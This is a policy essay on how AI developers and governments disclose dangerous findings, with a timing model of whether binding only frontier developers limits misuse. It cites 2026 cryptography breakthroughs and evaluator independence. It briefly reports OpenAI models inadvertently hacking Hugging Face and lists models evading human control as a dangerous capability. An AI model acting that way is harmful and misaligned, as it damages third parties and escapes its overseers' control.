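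### Speed and freedom from censorship

Defenders of voluntary norms can reply that a law would often come too late. In April 1940 the government's uranium committee was still leaving secrecy to the physicists, and an admiral at its meeting suggested that they censor themselves. Breit organized this by letter within weeks. Legislators also have to define the dangerous information in advance, whereas reviewers inside a laboratory can judge each paper as it comes. If the reviewers are too strict, they can change their minds the following month without waiting for a new statute.

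The other advantage is that a company that declines to publish its own work has not been censored. This is convincing when the company decides freely, but less so when the government is an important customer or regulator. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech that the officials dislike. If Gilmore's account of Xerox is right, the NSA came close to such coercion. When the agency reportedly asked three laboratories to pause their cryptography research in 2026, one of them had already seen how an export control letter could hurt its business.

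An informal request can leave a researcher with less protection than a formal order, because the employer makes the decision. The researcher then has no government order to challenge and may never learn the reason. The 1981 cryptography scheme offered authors an explanation and an appeal, and a laboratory could offer its staff the same.

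## Tiered disclosure to governments, vetted experts and other developers

The voluntary cryptography scheme of 1981 let the NSA read a paper before the public did. Tiered disclosure extends this idea to several groups.

### How a tiered system works

Suppose a laboratory's unreleased model finds a flaw in the software that controls a common kind of water pump. An invented schedule for disclosing it might look like this:

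| Day | Recipient | What the recipient gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A government office | The full report, including a working attack |
| 2 | The software's maker | The full report |
| 30 | Water companies | The repair, and the signs of an attack |
| 45 | Other AI developers | The kind of request that led the model to the flaw |
| 120 | The public | The full report |

Someone first has to decide whether the flaw belongs on such a schedule. The laboratory knows the finding best but may want to protect its product. An official may know from intelligence reports that a hostile state already knows about the flaw, but may want to exploit it.

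A short list of vetted recipients is less likely to leak the research, but it leaves out people who need to act on it. Many water companies, for example, are too small for anyone in government to know by name. Publication can follow on a fixed date or after an event, such as the repair of most pumps. People who find software flaws often prefer a fixed date, because a software maker that controls the timing has little reason to fix the flaw quickly.

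Appeals are the hardest part to design because people can appeal only decisions they know about. A researcher who wants to publish sooner can object, but a water company can't ask to join the list of recipients if nobody has told it about the flaw. The review panel in the 1981 scheme heard only from authors.

Tiered disclosure is most useful when the early recipients can fix something, but they have nothing to fix when the disclosure is the training method that cuts costs tenfold. Officials could use the warning to prepare for more groups having capable models, but rival laboratories would adopt the method.

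### A central clearinghouse

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a reporting system for the United States, loosely modelled on how researchers report software flaws. It covers model capabilities such as helping non-experts make weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws on a large scale, or evading human control. A "finder", such as a developer or independent researcher, reports a capability to a government coordinator. The coordinator passes noteworthy reports to "defenders", mainly agencies responsible for a particular danger. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the public finds out.

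The proposal describes two hypothetical cases. In one, a developer learns before release that its model is good at hacking, and the government and developers use that ability to protect critical infrastructure. In the other, improvements to an open-source biological design tool make it meaningfully better at designing pathogens, and reports let governments follow the progress of such tools and gradually develop countermeasures.

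The scheme depends largely on what finders must report. Many experts whom O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Companies may swamp the coordinator with reports if they fear punishment for silence, or send too few if they doubt whether the law protects their reports. The proposal therefore recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, or a suitable non-profit lead work on a common language for describing and ranking reports. It also recommends that Congress name the coordinator and strengthen the reporting requirements.

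*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* considers only American companies, law and agencies. Its compulsory reporting would have built on a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The plan is still a good way to help researchers who have an alarming result and may not know whom to call. But it consists mostly of duties to disclose, and it gives defenders a head start only if the finder also does not publish. It also would not cover a cheaper training method, because it applies only to what models can do.

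### Sharing among developers

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, arranges information sharing among companies. In March 2025 its members, by then including Amazon and Meta, announced an agreement to exchange information about weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempted misuse, and worrying capabilities. Sharing is most clearly useful for jailbreaks, because one that works on one company's model often works on another's. If OpenAI warns Anthropic privately about a jailbreak, both can block it before it spreads.

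Self-interest limits what members share, since none has a commercial reason to give its rivals the tenfold cheaper training method. A start-up outside the Forum, or a Chinese developer whose model has the same weakness, may hear nothing. The members would then have safer products than their smaller competitors, partly because of what they told one another.

Developers can also examine each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2025 with models that were already public, and published the results. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reports that the two also came close to a testing agreement. A rival has the skill and incentive to find serious faults, but it also has an incentive to exaggerate them, so it is important to publish the tests.

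### Early access to a model

A developer can restrict access to a model as well as to a finding. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public but gave it to a few dozen organisations, mainly large technology companies and groups that maintain widely used software. The aim was for them to repair their code before others had similar models. The Commerce Department's June list of organisations that could use Mythos 5 worked in much the same way.

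OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February 2026, relies more on applications. Security workers can verify their identity, and companies can apply for whole teams. Choosing partners by name is faster and makes sense when a few companies write the most widely used software. Applications give smaller defenders a chance to gain access, and public criteria would give rejected applicants a basis for appeal.

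Sharing a model spreads knowledge differently from sharing a report, because each partner can use the model to make its own findings. A bank that uses it to check its systems will probably discover flaws in components that thousands of other firms also use. Unless the access agreement states whom the bank must tell about them, the developer has increased the number of organizations holding dangerous information from one to dozens.

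### Biological data

Microsoft researchers and their partners disclosed a biological finding in tiers. They had used AI design tools to redesign dangerous proteins so that order-screening software used by DNA manufacturers often failed to recognise them. They first told the software's makers, who improved it. The paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025, but the riskier data and code went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit that checks who is asking and why before it releases them.

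In early 2026 a group of scientists proposed a general scale in the same journal. Its five Biosecurity Data Levels are named after the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Most biological data would stay open. The tightest controls would cover data that connect a pathogen's genetic sequence to properties such as how easily it spreads, because a model trained on such data could learn to predict or design those properties.

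Controlling data is a sensible addition to controlling models. The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA, left out training data from viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. But anyone with suitable data can restore some of the missing knowledge by training the model further, so the omission works better if such data are hard to get.

This approach suits new data much better than old data, which have already been copied around the world. It could also hinder useful work. A virologist at a little-known institute might wait months for data that a famous university gets in days, even if both want to make a vaccine. It would help to publish a time limit for decisions and allow appeals to someone other than whoever controls the data.

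### The lattice cryptography papers

In November 2026 Anthropic used tiered disclosure for a finding about lattice cryptography, then made the finding public after two weeks. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and security depends on how hard it is to solve problems such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position. Giving the lattice a repeating algebraic structure makes the system more efficient but may help an attacker. ML-KEM, which sets up secret keys, and ML-DSA, which makes digital signatures, are two NIST standards that use structured lattices and should resist quantum computers.

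Unreleased Claude models found a new attack on problems of this kind. It needs a large quantum computer and runs in "quasi-polynomial" time, which describes how quickly the number of steps grows with the size of the lattice. If that number grew like 2<sup>*n*</sup>, doubling the size *n* of each structured part from 256 to 512 would raise it from 2<sup>256</sup> to 2<sup>512</sup>. If it grew like *n*<sup>log<sub>2</sub> *n*</sup>, a simple quasi-polynomial formula, the same doubling would raise it only from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>81</sup>. These formulas show only the pattern of growth, because they omit enormous factors in the real attack.

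According to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, Anthropic sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on November 16. On November 28, *The Guardian* reported that AI laboratories were holding back findings that might upend the security of the whole internet, and rumours spread. Twenty-one cryptographers from universities and industry announced a panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), to assess such advances. On November 30, Anthropic published four papers, one describing the attack and three strengthening confidence in a slower alternative.

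CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) came out the same day, two weeks after several members had received the drafts. The panel concluded that the attack needs vastly more computation against ML-KEM and ML-DSA than older attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. Even 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations would be far too few to break the weakest versions. The new attack gains its advantage as *n* grows, but both standards keep *n* at 256 and increase the number of structured parts to get extra security. Anthropic had found no better attack for ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices.

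CIRG nevertheless expected others to improve the attack soon, and could not tell whether the improvements would threaten real systems. It advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level they can support, and combine systems with different mathematical foundations. It also wanted NIST to standardise more alternatives.

In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits, Ryan (2026) said that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography. NIST (2026) announced on December 3 that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards. It urged organisations to adopt those standards faster, starting with high-risk systems.

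This was a good case for a short delay followed by full publication. The papers described an attack that nobody, including criminals, could use. The delay let specialists prepare a reliable explanation. Without one, a headline about a broken standard might have persuaded companies to stay with older systems. Once the papers were public, cryptographers outside the panel could check its reasoning.

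CIRG asked AI laboratories to go further and report what they had tried, which systems had resisted, and how much effort they had spent on each. Failed attacks are useful evidence because they give people reason to trust the systems that survived. Reporting them might save an attacker some wasted effort, but it would help people who have to choose a replacement much more.

### Weaknesses in cryptography now in use

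Two days after the lattice papers, American officials acknowledged the separate weaknesses in cryptography already in use. Their joint statement, which Matishak and Martin quote, denied "an immediate and widespread threat". Anthropic and OpenAI later said that these weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed.

The government has received the companies' reports on the discoveries. Some technology firms have received partial information. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something." British officials have confirmed that an undisclosed discovery exists. Everyone else has only been advised to move to post-quantum cryptography quickly, and neither the government nor the two laboratories have named the affected algorithms.

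The NSA's advice revealed part of the secret when it told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to remove several encryption methods. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026), who maintains a widely used cryptography library, compared this guidance with the agency's usual recommendations. He concluded the same day that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect a large share of web traffic, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. RSA, the other main system in use, might still serve as a stopgap.

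Other hints are only partly consistent. Prince told people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that the security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a reliable source that one 256-bit curve was broken. Schneier warned that cryptographers may call a curve "broken" even when the attack is still impractical. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the announcements. A hospital deciding what to replace first would have trouble knowing whom to believe.

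If Valsorda is right, withholding the algorithm's name has kept clear instructions from ordinary users while hiding little from specialists. The method, which an attacker needs most, is still secret. But someone who knows which system is weak also knows where to direct a capable model. Secrecy also cannot protect messages that spies have already recorded. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information to read later.

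Anthropic and OpenAI are also strengthening safeguards on their commercial and internal models so that the models don't help develop attacks on widely used cryptography. Sources quoted by Geo News say that Anthropic's cryptography research has been on hold since October and that Google's nearly stopped in November.

The NSA disputes part of this account, pushing back on reports that it had asked for a pause, according to a December 8 article, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has publicly accepted that the government should decide "who sees what when" in this field. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that others in the industry and independent experts think controls on the research would damage national security.

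| | Lattice papers | Weaknesses in current cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| Systems affected | Some structured lattices, in theory | Some systems now in use, which officials have not named |
| Early recipients | Independent cryptographers and the US government | The US government and at least some companies |
| What the public has | Four full papers | Warnings and advice |
| When the public gets the method | After two weeks | No announced date |
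| Who can check the assessment | Anyone with the expertise | Only people with access to the findings |

Handling the two findings differently is reasonable, since the second might help an attacker long before every system has changed. The lack of a publication date is harder to defend. Officials could promise to release the method once most important systems have changed, or at least review every few months whether to keep it secret.

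### Whether the public can check the insiders

Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, objects that the people who could explain the discoveries are staying silent. Soghoian understands that they have sworn secrecy and risk losing access to information about the biggest event in their field if they speak. Academic cryptographers would normally be the best critics of the government's account, but a briefing that depends on their continued silence gives them a personal reason not to criticise that account.

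The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, so a weakness can be useful to it until other people repair it. The government decides whether to disclose or withhold a flaw through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which Soghoian thinks favours secrecy. Outsiders can't tell whether the NSA already knew about these weaknesses, and the companies make this harder to investigate by withholding the exact dates of their discoveries.

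Early knowledge has commercial value too. Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, fell sharply after the December 2 announcement, and anyone who knew beforehand could have sold first. There is no evidence that anyone did. A fully briefed company also knows which systems to replace first, while its competitors have to replace everything or guess. The government should therefore record who received what information and when, and publish the record after the danger has passed.

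Defenders of secrecy argue that people can follow good advice without seeing the evidence for it, much as they install a software update without reading about the flaw it fixes. This works for a small update, but replacing an organisation's cryptography is expensive and can interrupt important services. Soghoian fears that frightened organisations will rush the work and cause failures. Their managers need to know whether they have months or years to finish it.

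Soghoian recommends briefing cryptographers, letting them speak, and having NIST represent the government instead of the NSA. That would help, but changing who speaks for the government might achieve little by itself. NIST named no algorithms in its own statement, and the confidence it expressed seems to concern only the published lattice research.

A laboratory could also publish a cryptographic hash of its report, a short fingerprint that reveals nothing useful about the contents. When the laboratory later releases the report, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text existed on the earlier date and hasn't changed. Outsiders still couldn't judge a secret decision while it mattered, but they could check afterwards whether officials and companies had described the danger honestly, which might make both more careful.

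### What outside evaluators may publish

Outside evaluators are supposed to reduce this dependence on insiders. A developer shows them confidential models and records, and they tell the public how safe the developer's work is. They can't inform the public well if the developer decides what they publish.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), an October report based on two people familiar with the talks, found that in private negotiations both companies had sought significant control over publication. They were still asking for strict control on October 5, according to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters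 says*, but by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

The companies said they were worried about trade secrets, since some evaluators work inside the laboratory and could carry what they learn to a rival. They discussed having their own staff watch these evaluators, which could discourage employees from speaking frankly to an evaluator. They also discussed barring an evaluator from working inside two laboratories at once, which would protect secrets without affecting the published report.

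Both companies disputed the overall account. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before control their own methods, findings and publications, but that it can review and approve a new firm's reports until the firm understands Anthropic's models. OpenAI denied wanting a right to approve entire reports. It said that it normally cuts confidential details and that evaluators may tell readers if the cuts are large. According to one contract that Reuters saw, laboratories already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent.

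Anthropic is right that a new evaluator can misunderstand its systems, but it could correct mistakes without a right to approve the report. Such a right is particularly awkward when the company also pays the evaluator. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, and that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

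Trade secrets and safety evidence also overlap, as one person told Reuters. Suppose an evaluator learns that a laboratory has the tenfold cheaper training method. The laboratory has a strong commercial reason to keep it secret, and there may be a security reason too. But the method also means the laboratory's next model could be far more capable than its chip purchases suggest, and readers of the evaluation need to know that. The evaluator could report the size of the saving without explaining how the method works. If the laboratory objected even to that, someone other than the laboratory should decide whether to disclose it.

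## Does binding only frontier developers prevent misuse?

Whoever decides what a laboratory may disclose, a rule that binds only frontier developers is worth having only if their silence keeps dangerous findings from people who would misuse them. The case for such a rule has four premises:

1. Most dangerous AI findings originate at frontier developers.
2. Those findings stay exclusive to the developers for a useful time.
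3. Silence during that time reduces harm.
4. A developer-only rule costs less openness than a rule that binds everyone.

The benefit depends on what share of dangerous findings developers make, how soon hostile groups get those findings anyway, and how long others need to prepare. If developers make 70% of the dangerous findings, but half of those reach hostile groups before anyone can prepare, developers' silence helps with only 35% of all dangerous findings.

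### Where dangerous findings come from

Major discoveries cluster at the largest laboratories. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once, including a proof of a conjecture about which optimisation problems are hard even to approximate. Aaronson (2026) called it one of the biggest days in the history of mathematics in *The Mathocalypse*. Unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses in current cryptography. Developers also withhold some abilities when they release a model. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would initially get its strongest cybersecurity abilities.

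People outside the frontier developers now make important discoveries with models that anyone can buy. In November three computer scientists, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, posted a faster algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, the sets of links with the least total weight that connect every point in a network. Researchers had sought such an algorithm for decades. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the three credited OpenAI's 6.2 Astra with generating all the main ideas, which they said they then checked and simplified. A developer-only rule would not have covered their paper. The algorithm is harmless, though, and the same model might have refused to help with an attack on a bank's encryption.

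September's two factoring records are weaker evidence of what outsiders can do than they seem, because only one came from outside the frontier developers. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that multiply to make a much larger one. Eric Lu of Cognition, which makes AI coding tools, factored an 862-bit challenge number called RSA-260 with the help of AI agents, according to kjfriedo in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis, who works for the frontier developer Anthropic, factored the 896-bit RSA-896 with Claude.

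Neither record revealed a new weakness in RSA. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, explains that Claude adapted existing factoring software for graphics chips (GPUs), and the job took about 30 GPU-years over ten days, equivalent to about 1,100 chips running nonstop. Ordinary computers still can't break the 2,048-bit keys in common use, according to Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. The records show that AI helps people push a known attack further, and Lu's shows that they don't have to work at a frontier developer to do so.

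An attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme competing to become an American standard, gives a better idea of what a new discovery takes. Human experts had reviewed HAWK for more than two years. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the public could not use, found an improved attack in 60 hours for about $100,000, The Decoder reports. The researcher in charge was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly managed the project. A criminal group could afford that and would not need a specialist, but it would need an equally capable model that would not refuse the task.

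Binding only frontier developers rests on the premise that most dangerous findings come from them. Nobody has counted these findings by origin, and a count of published ones would be misleading because criminals keep theirs secret. The premise is plausible for findings that require an unreleased model. It is much weaker for algorithmic insights, because about half of those behind two well-known models needed only small experiments, by Barnett's estimate.

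### How long a finding stays exclusive

Two laboratories with similar models may find the same thing at about the same time. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP that had been open since the late 1970s. OpenAI released a proof later that day. Aaronson thought the techniques looked similar. The two proofs give different minimum sizes for the calculation they study, one growing like exp((log *n*)<sup>4/3</sup>) and the other like exp((log *n*)<sup>5/4</sup>), which suggests that neither company copied the other. The release dates are less informative, because OpenAI might have finished weeks earlier and published only when Anthropic did.

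A developer-only rule would bind both Anthropic and OpenAI, so if OpenAI independently made a discovery that Anthropic was keeping secret, that would not by itself make the discovery public. The danger is that a laboratory outside the rule gets an equally good model. Anthropic and OpenAI made this point when they confirmed the cryptographic weaknesses, noting that "American labs are not the only research labs".

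Open-weight models give a rough idea of how long that takes. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) looked up when a public closed model first matched each major open-weight model's score. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, compared only their cybersecurity skills.

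| Estimate | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, best open model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | General ability | 64 days at release, 93 days by December 3, 2026 |
| Raschka, best American open model (Amazon Ergo) | General ability | 175 days at release |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

The cybersecurity figure is the most relevant to findings about software flaws and encryption. But it probably understates how long a finding stays exclusive, because it is measured from a closed model's public release, and a laboratory can make a finding with a model it hasn't released. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company makes a finding four months before it releases the model, and open models match that model six or seven months after release, the finding could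 stay exclusive for ten or eleven months. It could stay exclusive for longer, since somebody has to point the open model at the right problem and pay for the search.

The frontier developers' lead could also be shorter than public comparisons suggest, because a foreign laboratory may have an unreleased model. A rival could match the tenfold cheaper training method without finding the same idea, by using any other method that saves as much.

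Some additions to the rule would achieve little. For example, a law that stopped Amazon from publishing its models would not lengthen the exclusivity period because, as the table shows, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was already about three months ahead of Amazon's Ergo.

### Staff, thieves and distillation

Outsiders can learn a finding from someone who already knows it instead of discovering it themselves. When a researcher moves from one frontier developer to another, the finding stays among companies the rule binds. According to Zeki Data, about 60% of the people who left DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. The other 40% matter more here because some of them may have joined employers the rule doesn't bind.

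Developers can also lose exclusive access through theft or accident. Value the Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* reports that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos and kept using it, though apparently not for attacks. Anthropic also accidentally exposed nearly 2,000 files of source code for about three hours. Neither incident is known to have released a dangerous finding, but both show that a company can fail to keep something secret even when it wants to.

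A disclosure restriction forbids publication but doesn't make research harder to steal. In a RAND study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) thought that self-regulation would leave security uneven across the industry. They expected compulsory government standards to protect best against theft by foreign states, but at the highest cost to developers. A legislator who wanted to keep research exclusive to frontier developers for long would also need security rules of this kind.

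In distillation, a rival trains its model on a better model's answers. This doesn't reveal a secret training method or a finding that the developer has kept out of the model, but it gives the rival some of the ability that produced the finding, and so brings it closer to making the discovery itself. A ban on publication has no effect on distillation because the rival needs only a customer account. The defence is to keep the model private or to detect suspicious use.

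Even a small monthly risk of a leak adds up over time. If the risk were 3% a month, for example, a secret would have an 89% chance of lasting four months but only a 30% chance of lasting forty.

### A timing model

Whether silence helps depends on who finishes first, defenders or attackers. Let

- *c* be the share of dangerous findings that the rule covers
- *E* be the exclusivity period, in months from the discovery until a hostile group has the finding anyway
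- *D* be the months defenders need if the developer publishes at once
- *S* be the months they need if the developer tells only a few of them.

*S* is usually longer than *D*, because fewer people can work on the problem and the rest don't know how urgent it is. If the developer publishes, people are exposed for *D* months. If it stays silent, they are exposed for *S* − *E* months, or not at all when defenders finish within the exclusivity period. The rule therefore prevents this share of the total exposure:

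*c* × (*D* − max(0, *S* − *E*)) / *D*

The numbers below are illustrative.

| | Flaw in software that updates itself | Weakness in cryptography built into many devices |
|---|---|---|
| Share of findings covered (*c*) | 80% | 40% |
| Exclusivity period (*E*) | 8 months | 6 months |
| Defenders' time after publication (*D*) | 3 months | 36 months |
| Defenders' time under secrecy (*S*) | 4 months | 40 months |
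| Exposure if the developer publishes | 3 months | 36 months |
| Exposure if the developer stays silent | None | 34 months |
| Share of total exposure prevented | 80% | 2% |

In the software case, the rule succeeds because defenders finish four months before attackers learn of the flaw. This depends on the flaw staying secret. If somebody leaked it after one month, people would be exposed for three months, the same as if the developer had published immediately.

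The rule fails in the cryptography case, where it would prevent only 6% of the exposure even if it covered every finding instead of 40%. Extending the exclusivity period to 24 months would help more, preventing 22% even at 40% coverage. Withholding findings does net harm if it delays defenders by more than the exclusivity period, which in this case means that they take more than 42 months.

The model's assumption that developers would otherwise publish at once inflates the rule's estimated benefit. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their cryptographic methods without any announced legal order. If companies would withhold half of the covered findings anyway, a law adds only half of the benefit in the table.

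The formula doesn't work for the training method that cuts costs tenfold, because it depends on defenders finishing a fix and here they have nothing to fix. Withholding the method can only delay its misuse, and algorithmic progress will make capable models cheaper in the meantime.

### Deadlines for replacing weak cryptography

The weaknesses in current cryptography are a real test of the timing model, but the companies refuse to say when they found them, and that date is important to the test. If they found them in September 2026 and the discovery stays exclusive for ten or eleven months, that period would end in July or August 2027.

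Some defenders, including Anthropic and OpenAI, plan to finish by then. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) lists dates for others. Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates that prove a website is genuine, hopes to offer quantum-resistant ones from early February. On March 15, Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting one common type of key used to sign certificates. Cloudflare has moved its target from 2029 to 2027.

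Others will upgrade years later. Under an executive order from June 2026, organisations have until 2030 to replace the way their most important systems exchange keys, and until 2031 to replace their digital signatures, according to Matishak and Martin. Federal agencies have until 2035 to finish. The companies' silence could therefore protect people using an up-to-date browser to visit a well-run website, but do little for a government office with old equipment. The companies have not said whether an attack would need a quantum computer. If it would, everyone has more time than these dates suggest.

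When officials partly announce a secret, they may also slow defenders down, because a manager who hears conflicting messages might reasonably wait for clearer instructions. On the day of the reassuring joint statement, the NSA separately called the discoveries a significant threat. *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still change systems quickly.

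The *Financial Times* reported the companies' part in the discoveries two days before they confirmed it, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). But the method, which matters far more to an attacker, has apparently not leaked.

### What developers' silence costs

A developer-only rule restricts fewer people than a general one. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that released a national model with its weights, data and training code, and a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Both might have to ask permission under a general ban on publishing training methods, but not under a developer-only rule.

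But each withheld paper may be a greater loss, because frontier developers have findings that nobody else can produce or check. For example, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK in July 2026, and *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that it affected no system in use. A broad restriction on AI-assisted code-breaking would still have covered it. Anthropic could have told NIST privately, but engineers elsewhere might have kept building products around a scheme they wrongly thought was strong.

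Outside scrutiny also catches mistakes. When OpenAI released its 372 results, only some came with computer-checked proofs, and Aaronson thought people had so far understood almost none of them. Mathematicians could start reading them the same day. If a restricted finding contains an error, only the developer's staff and a few officials can notice it. If they miss it, they may spend money defending against an attack that doesn't work.

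The premise that the restriction would withhold little useful research is therefore true if the restricted subject is narrow. It becomes doubtful if the rule covers everything frontier developers learn about cryptography, biology or training, because much of that is harmless and some of it isn't available elsewhere.

### Risky use inside the laboratory

A disclosure restriction does not limit how a developer uses its own research. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, in July 2026. OpenAI later admitted it could have reacted sooner. Nobody had published anything dangerous, so a publication ban would not have helped.

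Likewise, a laboratory that may not publish the cheaper training method can still use it to train a far more capable model, run that model on its own computers, and lose control of it. The laboratory also has an advantage over every competitor for as long as no one else has the method. The Rupture Brief similarly objects that secrecy about cryptography is making knowledge of the internet's weak points the "private holding" of two companies and the officials they consult.

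Supporters can answer that the rule is meant to stop outsiders from misusing research, and that accidents inside a laboratory call for a different law. This is a fair answer as long as that other law exists. Without it, the restriction could make internal accidents more likely, because independent researchers can't warn a company about the dangers of a method they have never heard of. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring developers to tell a regulator how they use restricted findings.

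### Binding everyone, or nobody

People who want restrictions to bind everyone think the exclusivity period is too short to help much. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States alone stopped developing more advanced AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. These estimates date from 2025 and concern halting development rather than withholding research, but the same reasoning applies to both. Only a rule that covers nearly all capable researchers could make the exclusivity period long enough for slow repairs.

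The timing model supports this reasoning, but it doesn't support a general rule that applies in only one country. An American law that bound universities and journalists would cover a larger share of findings, but that share hardly matters in the cryptography example, and the law would do little to delay a laboratory in Beijing. The government would also have to silence people it can't identify in advance, as it found when Hansen's letter appeared during the case against *The Progressive*. Global coverage would solve more of the problem, but the MIRI team admits that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

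Opponents of any restriction can draw the opposite conclusion from the same short exclusivity period. They argue that if hostile groups will have the finding within a year anyway, it is better to tell every defender now. Mozilla is also concerned about power, and compares closed AI developers to the company that once tried to control people's access to the web.

The argument for telling every defender is persuasive when repairs depend on many people who would not otherwise hear about the problem. It is much less persuasive for an ordinary software flaw, which one company can often fix in weeks if nobody publishes it first. OpenAI, Anthropic and other signatories of an August letter on cyber defence called this kind of head start the "defenders' window", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). The head start is just as useful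 even though the companies that signed sell the models that create the need for it.

The December warnings do not settle this disagreement. Cloudflare brought its deadline forward by two years although nobody had published the method, which suggests that a warning can be enough. But Cloudflare had received a private briefing, and most organisations that need to replace their cryptography have not.
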